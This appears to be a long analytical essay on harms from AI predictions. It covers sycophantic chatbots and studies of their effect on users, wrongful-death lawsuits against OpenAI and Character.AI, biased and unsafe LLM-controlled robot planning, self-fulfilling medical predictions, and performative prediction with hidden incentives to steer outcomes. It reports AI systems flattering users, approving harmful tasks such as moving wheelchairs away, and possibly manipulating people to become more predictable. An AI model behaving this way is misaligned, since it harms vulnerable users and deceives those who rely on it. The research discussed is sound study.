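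A model can affirm a user many times in a row even if its replies don't influence each other. If it affirms 90% of the time in half of conversations, because of their topic, and 10% of the time in the other half, it affirms 50% of the time overall, but about 17% of ten-reply conversations will contain only affirmations. A transcript full of agreement therefore doesn't prove that the early replies led to the later ones. Researchers could test this by replacing an early affirmation with a critical reply and rerunning the rest of the conversation.

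Some chatbots also carry information from one conversation into the next. OpenAI has seen cases in which this memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a general effect.

### What sycophantic replies do to people

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

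Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the average rating after sycophantic replies minus the average after critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
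| Imagined conflict, with replies credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. Even there, participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and about 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

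Critical replies mentioned the other person and their point of view more often, which may be part of the explanation. Neither a warm, human-sounding style nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI made a detectable difference to these judgements, although participants trusted a reply less if they were told it came from an AI than if they believed a person had written it. Some of the people screening résumés had likewise followed advice they thought was poor. A label telling users that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them. The effects were stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective, and many of them described the sycophantic chatbot as "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view.

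The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of each gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. The same gaps could appear if disapproving replies made people doubt themselves and approving replies had no effect. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants tended to take one as approval. A group that received no reply at all would have avoided that problem.

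Being less willing to apologise is much less serious than psychological harm. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for fairly minor conflicts in the live chat, to avoid distressing anyone. The effects did not depend on the personality traits they measured, so they conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. But the experiments did not set out to recruit people with delusions or suicidal thoughts, and each participant had at most one short conversation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites the work when it warns that sycophancy can harm psychologically vulnerable users. The danger is plausible, since someone in crisis may have few people to contradict the chatbot, but these experiments did not test it.

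### Two lawsuits over suicides

Most of what the public knows about the most serious cases comes from lawsuits. Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to end his life and gave him instructions, that OpenAI put profit before children's safety, and that it failed to warn parents of known dangers. His conversations with ChatGPT began months before the April update, so the update can't explain the direction they first took.

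OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, since its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. It also says Raine told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI argues that the complaint quotes selectively from the conversations, which remain under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

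The case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a court order on whether to handle the lawsuits together, lists Raine's among them. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge took over. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination keeps the courts from hearing the same arguments repeatedly, but it doesn't settle whether any family's claims are true.

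The families' lawsuits depend heavily on whether courts treat ChatGPT as a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so those rules would not apply. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, and that it is unclear whether they will treat language models differently. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices, such as favouring emotional closeness over safety, are defects. The National Law Review expects their lawyers to demand internal safety evaluations to support the allegation of "sycophantic design". These could show whether OpenAI knew that its training rewarded agreement and what it did about it. Eight states have also sued OpenAI in their own courts over its safeguards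 for vulnerable users, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*.

An earlier lawsuit got further in court. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, for negligence, wrongful death and product liability, among other claims. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a service whose output was protected speech.

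In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. Commentators disagree about whether she decided that the chatbot was a product. One article is titled *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* states that the question remained open. The parties settled before the court ruled on whether the claims were true, so it made no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

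### What the evidence can show about cause

Transcripts record what a chatbot and a user wrote, and when, but not what the user would have done without the chatbot. If OpenAI is right that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, then ChatGPT did not start them, but people already at risk are also the most likely to be harmed by a reply that encourages them. The question is whether Raine would have lived if the replies had been different, and this can rarely be known with certainty from a single case. Courts don't require certainty, so a future verdict for or against OpenAI would not settle the scientific question.

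Adding up cases does not show whether a chatbot contributes to suicides. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, a chatbot with 500 million users would see 50,000 of them die this way annually, many soon after a conversation with it, even if it had no influence on anyone. If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, another 500 people would die each year, and nobody could tell which deaths those were. Distress may also lead people to use chatbots more, which would link heavy use to suicide even if chatbots were harmless.

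Lawsuits and published case reports are also selective, because they start from people who came to harm. Someone whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue. The 33 lawsuits therefore cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, or whether chatbots prevent more harm than they cause. Company usage figures show how many people a bias in a chatbot's answers could reach, but not what happens to them afterwards. For example, OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to IBTimes UK.

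AI companies are better placed than anyone to fill this gap. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared its performance with the old one's. A company that assigned versions at random could also compare how often each group expressed hopelessness or increasingly fixed beliefs over the following weeks. This could show whether a more agreeable model worsens the states of mind that come before a crisis. Deaths would be too rare to compare. At the rate assumed above, a million users would have about two suicides a week, and chance alone could easily double or halve that number.

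### Whether the model had to foresee the harm

If training has made agreement likely enough, a language model will agree with a user's delusion whether or not it represents the danger of encouraging it. It may well represent that danger, since text about people in crisis describes what happens to them. In these cases the user is the one who acts on the output, and the bias causes harm by influencing the user's own beliefs and decisions.

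It is harder to say whether the model chooses its replies for their effects. GPT-2 in the hotline experiment had learned to copy biased sentences, and its training did not depend on how readers reacted. Training on approval does, because it rewards the model according to a reader's reaction. Bengio and colleagues argue that such training explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them, and so pushes models towards influencing the world rather than just answering honestly. They contrast it with training that ignores the consequences of a model's answers.

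Effects on people help determine which replies training reinforces, but that doesn't mean the trained model picks each reply by predicting its effect. Flowers have bright colours because plants that attracted bees left more offspring, but no flower predicts what a bee will do. Similarly, a sycophantic model may just have a habit of agreeing, acquired because agreement pleased raters during training. It would then have no agency, even though its training selected for an outcome.

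Researchers could test whether a model flatters out of fixed habit or tracks what the user would approve of by telling it that a particular user dislikes praise and values criticism. A model with a fixed habit would keep flattering, while one that tracked approval would become critical. Becoming critical would not prove agency, since the model could have learned a rule about criticising people who ask for it. It would be more convincing if the model found new ways to win approval when the familiar ones stopped working.

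Training on thumbs-up ratings rewards a reply for how the user feels at that moment, but a worsening delusion may take weeks to show. Rewarding longer-term reactions would not necessarily help. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were about 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot than to the critical one, so a developer who rewarded return visits would be training the model to make people dependent on it. Even without changing the reward, a developer can select a model for its effect on people when choosing which version to release. OpenAI also considered usage patterns and users' ratings in these decisions, and it released the April update because the trial users liked it.

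## Robots that act on a model's text

A dispatcher can ignore a model's advice, but when a language model controls a robot, software carries out the text without anyone deciding whether to follow it. In the police example, where half of all readers followed the advice, a machine that followed it every time would double the injuries that the bias adds.

### From text to movement

A robot gets an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request for something to eat. Software combines the instruction with a written description of the scene, and the language model produces the next step or a whole plan. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) bases its tests on one such method, SayCan.

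SayCan starts from a fixed list of actions that the robot knows how to perform, each with a short description such as "find an apple" or "go to the table". The language model gives the probability of each description as a continuation of the instruction. A separate estimate gives the probability that the robot can complete the action from its current position. The software multiplies the two and picks the action with the highest score:

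score of an action = P(description | instruction) × P(robot completes it | current state)

Suppose the model gives "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.6 and "go to the table" 0.3. If the robot is across the room, it might have a 0.1 chance of picking up the apple and a 0.9 chance of getting to the table. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the table.

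In other systems, the model writes the whole plan at once. Software that engineers call a scaffold gives the model its inputs and turns its text into actions. One line of the plan might be `Wipe(StoveBurner_1, Cloth_1)`, which the scaffold matches to a particular burner and cloth before running the routine that moves the arm. The model doesn't need a goal for this to work, because the scaffold treats whatever the model writes as a command.

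SayCan always takes the action with the highest score, so a small bias in the model's probabilities can determine what the robot does every time, as in the police example.

### How a description of a person changes the action

In an earlier experiment, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, 2022) studied an existing robot program that used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. The program identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people, and chose women as "doctors" less often than it chose men.

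Azeem and colleagues extended this work to language models and a wider range of tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, an open base model, on decisions taken from robotics research, such as how far to stand from someone or whom to rescue first. For each decision, they wrote an unfinished sentence with a gap for a description of a person. They filled the gap with more than 70 descriptions, covering gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and recorded the probability of each possible ending. They did not use a robot, and assumed that one could carry out every option equally well, so only the model's probabilities mattered.

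In the security task, the model rated a person's risk as low, medium or high. Mistral gave "high" a probability of about 0.4 on average, but at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people. GPT-3.5 almost never chose "high", but gave it a probability of about 0.5 for Iraqi people. A patrol robot that rates someone as high risk could bring guards or police to a person who has done nothing wrong.

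The rescue results showed the opposite pattern. GPT-3.5 gave "low" priority an average probability of only about 0.1, but "low" was its most likely answer for people described as White, able-bodied, atheist or "normal", and for cisgender men and women (those whose gender matches their sex at birth). Mistral's average was about 0.4, and it gave "low" a probability of at least 0.5 for several groups, including White and able-bodied people but also Indian, Kenyan and Buddhist people.

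Azeem and colleagues regard most of this as positive, since disasters tend to hit disabled people and ethnic minorities harder. That may justify sending more help to a neighbourhood, but it doesn't do much to show which of two people under the same rubble is bleeding. A robot that left an injured man until last because of his race would harm him whether he was White or Black. As with the dispatch audit, checking only for familiar stereotypes would miss some of the danger.

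The rescue prompt contained nothing about the emergency except the description of the person, so a model's output will depend heavily on that description. A writer who calls someone "able-bodied" in an emergency may be implying that the person can get out alone. Details of injuries would probably shrink the differences, as clear evidence of violence did in the dispatch audit, but the researchers did not test this.

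Some of the differences depended on the word used for a group rather than on the group itself. GPT-3.5 predicted, with a probability of at least 0.8, that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty, but made no such prediction for a "Romani" person. When a hotel robot had to choose which guest to help with their luggage, GPT-3.5 favoured a White guest over an "African-American" one, but a "Black" guest over a White one. The same guest could therefore wait longer depending on which word someone else, or the robot's software, used to describe them.

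The description could reach the model in several ways. A person might mention their religion in conversation, or a manager might ask the robot to take an order from "the Chinese customer". Developers might also use software to guess such characteristics from camera images, which would add that software's mistakes to the language model's bias.

Treating everyone identically would not solve the problem, because some characteristics matter for some tasks. It makes sense not to ask a blind person to look for something across the room. But when GPT-3.5 chose whom to ask for help with a heavy box, it was on average 98 percentage points more likely to choose a nondisabled person than a disabled one, whatever the disability, even deafness, which doesn't stop anyone from lifting a box.

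### Harmful requests in ordinary words

Azeem and colleagues also tested whether chatbots would approve harmful tasks. In December 2023 they told each of four chatbots that it controlled a robot with arms and received accurate descriptions of what the robot's cameras saw. The chatbots rated a list of tasks as acceptable or unacceptable, and as feasible or impossible. Of the 31 harmful tasks, HuggingChat (running Llama 2) rated ten as acceptable, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) rated eight, Google's Gemini rated three, and Microsoft's Copilot rated one.

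The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids out of their reach. The prompt did not say that the owners had agreed. Someone who depends on a wheelchair can't leave a room without it, even to escape a fire.

Azeem and colleagues take the chatbots' acceptance of a request to remove a wheelchair as a sign of prejudice against disabled people. It could equally come from treating a wheelchair like any other object in the way. In that case the harm comes from failing to predict what happens to the owner, and a robot that tidied away everybody's belongings in the same way would still cause it. Researchers could test this by also asking the chatbots to take away something nondisabled people rely on, such as their coats in winter. If the chatbots accepted both requests, prejudice would be a less likely explanation.

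Wording made a large difference elsewhere in the test. All four chatbots rejected a task called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

Every chatbot also rated at least four harmful tasks as feasible, which the researchers counted as a form of approval. This is weaker evidence, because a robot with arms can steal a wallet, and a chatbot that correctly rates theft as feasible has not agreed to do it. Asking about acceptability as well as difficulty reduced errors from about a fifth of all ratings to about an eighth.

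The researchers ran each prompt once and called a system unsafe if it failed even once. That standard is reasonable for a machine that anyone can order to do anything, but it gives no estimate of how often a robot would fail. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the paper's publication in a robotics journal, Lindahl (2025) describes the study as the first to evaluate how such robots behave when they have personal information. All the evidence in the 2024 version is text from models.

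### Newer models and household hazards

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine newer models could avoid hazards that nobody points out to them. Each instruction is harmless in itself, such as heating a slice of potato in the microwave, but the scene may make it dangerous, for example if there is a metal spoon inside the microwave.

In one test, the models judged single actions, half of them safe and half unsafe. In the other, they planned 243 household tasks in scenes that averaged 12 potential hazards. The models received a complete written description of each scene, and a text-based simulator carried out their plans and checked for hazards before every step and at the end. These tests didn't use a physical robot either.

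The table gives percentages for five of the models. The last column is for prompts that included examples of safe plans, written safety guidelines and an instruction to look for hazards and revise the plan before carrying it out.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Tasks completed, no safety help | Tasks completed safely, no safety help | Tasks completed safely, with safety help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
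| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 93.4 | 35.8 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 82.3 | 25.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4 | 83.1 | 25.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 72.4 | 16.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 55.6 | 15.6 | 30.6 |

When Gemini completed a task without safety help, its plan set off at least one hazard 63% of the time, although it recognised almost every unsafe action when asked about one directly. Small errors adding up over a long plan can't explain this. If Gemini had missed each of 12 hazards independently 0.8% of the time, only about 9% of its plans would have been unsafe.

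A better explanation is that the model had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it while planning. The prompts for single actions included a safety reminder and a question about whether the action was safe, while the basic planning prompt included only a request for a plan that worked. With the full safety help, the share of Gemini's plans that set off a hazard fell to 15%, still above 9%. A model may therefore have trouble accounting for safety throughout a long plan even when it is checking for hazards.

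Not all of these hazards could injure someone. The simulator also counted dirty plates and open cabinets, and most of Gemini's remaining unsafe plans failed because of how they left the kitchen. But GPT-5-mini and Claude set off roughly 15% of the hazards in the second-highest of four severity levels, which includes putting an electrical device in water. The proprietary models in the table all date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

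GPT-5-mini also completed fewer tasks when it had to check its plan for hazards. It completed 61% with the check and 80% with the same examples and guidelines but no check. A developer who wants a useful robot may be tempted to leave the check out.

Across 5,558 test cases, *SafeMind* (2025) reports similar safety failures in leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, and in widely used robot-control systems. Adding three safety modules to a planner reduced the failures without much loss in completed tasks.

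A robot in a real home would have to work from an imperfect description of the scene. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) warns that a small error in perception or movement can injure someone there. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which social robots' person-detection software missed children, women and people with darker skin more often. If the software misses a child, even an excellent planner can't protect that child, and a bias against a group becomes a failure to foresee harm.

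### What better foresight would change

Most of the kitchen accidents happen because the robot doesn't predict what a step will lead to, or doesn't take it into account. *MADRA* (2025), a study of risk in household robots, argues that avoiding such hazards requires "causal simulation", the ability to predict bad outcomes from how objects interact. For example, a robot that predicts sparks will take the spoon out of the microwave before starting it. Better predictions should therefore reduce this kind of harm, provided that the robot uses them when planning.

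The safety check in the experiment by Farag and colleagues matters because a pure predictor can represent a bad outcome and still write the words that lead to it, as the police example showed. In the check, the model predicts what could go wrong and changes the plan to prevent it, so the robot system as a whole selects actions partly for their expected results. This is a limited form of agency by the definition used here, and it made the plans safer.

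Foresight does less to prevent discrimination. A rescue robot could predict exactly what will happen to the person it leaves until last and still rank people by ethnicity, because such a prediction doesn't show that ethnicity is the wrong basis for the choice. Better knowledge would help only when the bias comes from a factual mistake, such as assuming that a deaf person can't carry a box.

Foresight helps a system that aims at harm, or that obeys someone with that aim, as much as it helps one that tries to avoid harm, which is an argument against relying on foresight at all. Azeem and colleagues warn that abusers could use robots to control their partners. A robot that understands why a wheelchair matters would be better at trapping the woman who uses it, since the robot could also predict that she would reach for her phone, and could move that too.

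The argument is correct that foresight alone does not make a robot safe. But abusers can also exploit a robot that lacks foresight, because it will carry out a harmful order whenever the wording sounds ordinary. The two chatbots accepted the shower-room instruction even though they had rejected the same offence when it was named. To refuse the instruction as well, a model has to work out how the photographs would harm the people in them.

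## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can help prevent the harm it describes, as when a robot predicts sparks and takes the spoon out of the microwave. It can also cause that harm. Suppose a statistical model predicts that a patient will probably die. Doctors then decide that treatment would be futile and withhold it, and the patient dies. The prediction then appears correct in the hospital's records, even if treatment would have saved the patient.

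*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, a prediction that brings about its own truth. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* lists four conditions for one: people find the prediction credible, they use it, the patient's situation is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome follows. Some prophecies meet all four without changing the outcome. If the patient would have died even with treatment, withholding it changes only how the patient dies. The hospital can't tell afterwards whether withholding treatment changed the outcome, because nobody saw what treatment would have done.

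### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the harm can go unnoticed even when a hospital monitors its model. The models in the paper are simple statistical models rather than language models. Each estimates a patient's probability of some outcome, and doctors treat only patients whose probability is above a threshold.

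They call a model harmful if a group of patients does worse once the hospital uses it. They call it self-fulfilling if, once in use, it distinguishes patients who will have the outcome from those who won't at least as well as it did before. They measure this with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't, with ties counting as half.

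Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital that used to treat everyone decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a lower chance. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who wouldn't.

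Suppose 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. If the hospital starts using the model and stops giving radiotherapy to the second group, 20 more people die within six months, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model looks better because the extra deaths occur in the group that already had the worse prediction.

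The main result gives general conditions under which a model is self-fulfilling and harmful. It assumes that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, that it now treats only one of two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. When doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good outlook, the model will be self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers anyone's chance of a good outcome. It is also harmful if using it takes treatment away from a group that benefited. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, so a model that did well in earlier tests can still be self-fulfilling and harmful. Real hospitals are more complicated, but simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects.

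A hospital could also make the opposite mistake. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them effective drugs, fewer of them have heart attacks and the AUC may fall. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might then withdraw a model that was helping doctors save lives.

Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs. The radiotherapy model would fail this check, because it predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive when only 20% now do. But a model that helped doctors prevent heart attacks would fail too. In the preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

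Hospitals often respond to a failed calibration check by retraining the model on recent patients. The new radiotherapy model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and 20% of those patients would survive. The model would pass the check, and the recent records would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours to show that radiotherapy works.

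The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that rules out ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood, for anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. If this rule excluded stem-cell transplant patients, nobody would find out when better machines could save them.

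*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, although this leaves less data to learn from. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial measures the model's effect on patients directly, so a self-fulfilling model can't pass it just by being accurate.

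### The prediction that confirms itself

Medicine is one case of a wider problem, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) expresses mathematically. A prediction is performative if it influences the predicted outcome. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the name comes from "performative utterance", a philosophical term for words that do something rather than describe it, such as a promise. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

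Suppose that when a bank publishes a default probability of p, the real probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. If the bank publishes 0.2, the real probability is 0.3, so the forecast is wrong. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 0.4, the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The bank can reach 0.4 without knowing the formula. If it starts by publishing 0.2 and then keeps publishing the last figure it observed, it will observe 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on towards 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues call this end point performatively stable, meaning that the model has the lowest possible error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would not change it.

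Retraining converges here because each change in the forecast moves the default rate by only half as much. Stronger reactions can prevent this. If drivers avoided a road so eagerly that forecasting a jam with probability p made the real probability 1 − p, retraining would move a forecast of 0.2 to 0.8 and then back to 0.2, without ever reaching the correct forecast of 0.5.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that a stable predictor is one whose data can't refute it. The bank's records will keep matching its prediction that 40% of these customers default, but the bank will never learn from those records that only 30% would have defaulted if it had kept publishing 0.2.

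The forecast that scores best after publication may not be an honest one. Under the logarithmic loss used to train language models, an honest forecast of 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A forecast of 0.18 makes the real probability 0.29 and has an average loss of 0.64. This second forecast is 11 points too low, but it scores better because it makes defaults rarer and therefore easier to predict.

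Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest loss after publication. They use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast to show how this model differs from the stable one. In one version, with their parameters μ and ε both set to 0.2, the stable model gives heads a probability of 0.75 and is exactly right. The optimal model gives heads a probability of 0.83, which raises the real probability only to 0.77, but its average squared error is lower. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the stable model can be worse than the optimal one by an arbitrarily large amount in other examples.

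### When two predictions would both come true

Some questions have more than one self-consistent answer. Suppose a model predicts a patient's chance of survival. If it predicts 10%, doctors withhold treatment and 10% of such patients survive. If it predicts 50%, doctors treat them and 50% survive. Either forecast turns out to be correct once doctors act on it.

A forecast of 0.1 is easier to score well on than a forecast of 0.5. The expected log loss is −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is about 0.33 at 0.1 and 0.69 at 0.5. A process that selects models by their accuracy after deployment will therefore favour the forecast of 0.1, which steers the hospital towards letting more patients die. The process favours whichever outcome is more predictable, so if treatment saved 95% of patients, it would favour the forecast that leads to treatment, with a loss of about 0.20.

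Ordinary retraining doesn't make this comparison. A hospital whose first model predicts 0.5 will treat its patients, see half of them survive, and keep predicting 0.5. A hospital whose first model predicts 0.1 will keep predicting 0.1. With retraining, the initial prediction therefore determines which prediction comes true, whereas a company that tries both models and keeps the one with the lower loss chooses by accuracy.

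Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this choice more dangerous than the influence of the prediction. People consult a predictor because they want to act on its answer, so some influence is intended. But when several answers are self-consistent, a capable system might learn to use the rule that picks between them to bring about outcomes it favours. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule, which leaves the system nothing to choose. For simple questions and under a mild assumption, this set is a range from the probability without a forecast to a self-consistent probability. In the loan example, if 25% of customers would default without any forecast, the system would report 25% to 40%.

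### Retraining a language model on its own effects

A text predictor that trains on a fixed collection of text gets no direct reward for influencing the world. The text is already written, so the model's predictions can't change the next word, and the model can't make later words easier to predict by steering a passage towards a dull topic.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare this training to predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into collected text. They hope to get a myopic model, which makes each prediction as accurate as possible rather than choosing early predictions to make later ones easier. But they also list other things a trained language model might be, including an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy. Training doesn't directly reward steering, which makes such an agent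 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A model can help produce the text that developers use to train the next one. The web now contains chatbots' answers and people's responses to them, and a company may also train on its own records. Each training run still uses fixed text, but that text reflects the previous model's effects.

Suppose the call centre in the police example retrains its model on its own dispatch records. As before, half the dispatchers follow the advice. The others send police to 45% of calls, whether or not they mention the group. If the software samples its words from the model's probabilities, police go to 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 50% of calls that mention the group and 45% of other calls. Retraining on these records halves the bias, from ten percentage points to five.

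If the software always picks the likelier word, the bias grows instead. Police then go to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 72.5% of calls that mention the group and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% of other calls. Retraining therefore raises the bias from 10 points to 50, where it stays because the likelier word for each kind of call hasn't changed. The new model accurately matches the call centre's records, and no step in the process was designed to produce this bias.

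Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored such loops in a thought experiment about Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that learns only to make better predictions. If someone keeps acting on the machine's predictions and the machine keeps learning from the results, it can end up making predictions that confirm themselves, even though its learning algorithm does not search for them. A machine that had learned to anticipate this process might give the self-confirming prediction immediately.

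In one reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) compares learning algorithms to dualists, who believe that the mind is separate from the physical world. A predictor that does not represent itself as part of the world has no basis for taking the effects of its own predictions into account. This makes deliberate steering less likely, but predictions can still be self-fulfilling, as in the call centre, where the bias grew even though the model did not represent itself.

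### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a system to change its own data. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

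In one test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step. The high guess adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on one number and removes the error on the other. A learner that guesses high is accepting a less accurate prediction of one number to make the other predictable at the next step.

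Ordinary training passed this test, as learners almost never discovered the trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners in large populations often began to guess high. Success was still measured by prediction error, but a learner that had made its own future easier to predict now scored better than the others, so the method copied it.

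In another test, a learner chooses each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The learner is set to value only the current round, so it should always defect. Population-based training often taught it to cooperate anyway, which shows that setting a learner to ignore future rewards doesn't guarantee that it will. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, also taught it to cooperate in three of five runs, without any copying between learners. The learner usually repeated its last action, so cooperating tended to coincide with the better rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

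The third experiment simulated a news service whose recommender learns to predict which articles users will click. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Because the simulation was built so that recommendations would change users, the experiment shows only that selection can increase the change. It did so only among recommenders more than 60% accurate. Below that accuracy, recommenders trained with selection changed users less than those with ordinary training did.

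Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice would benefit whichever learner came next. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, except in some settings with small populations, but did not work for the news service.

These learners were tiny. In the cooperation test, a single number determined the learner's behaviour, so the learner could not have contained a plan or a model of consequences. The steering came from the procedure that selected which learners to copy.

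AI companies also choose between models by testing them on users, as OpenAI did before releasing its GPT-4o update. That test measured whether users liked the replies. If a company instead compared models by how well they predicted users' next messages, it would favour models that made users more predictable.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes language models that were trained to predict their own behaviour. The models learned to do so, but the training also changed their behaviour, so a model's predictions could be accurate about how it used to behave and wrong about how it behaves now. This resembles the bank that publishes a prediction of 0.2 and produces a default rate of 0.3. The result shows that the effect occurs in language models, but not that they choose predictions to make themselves easier to predict.

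### When an accident becomes steering

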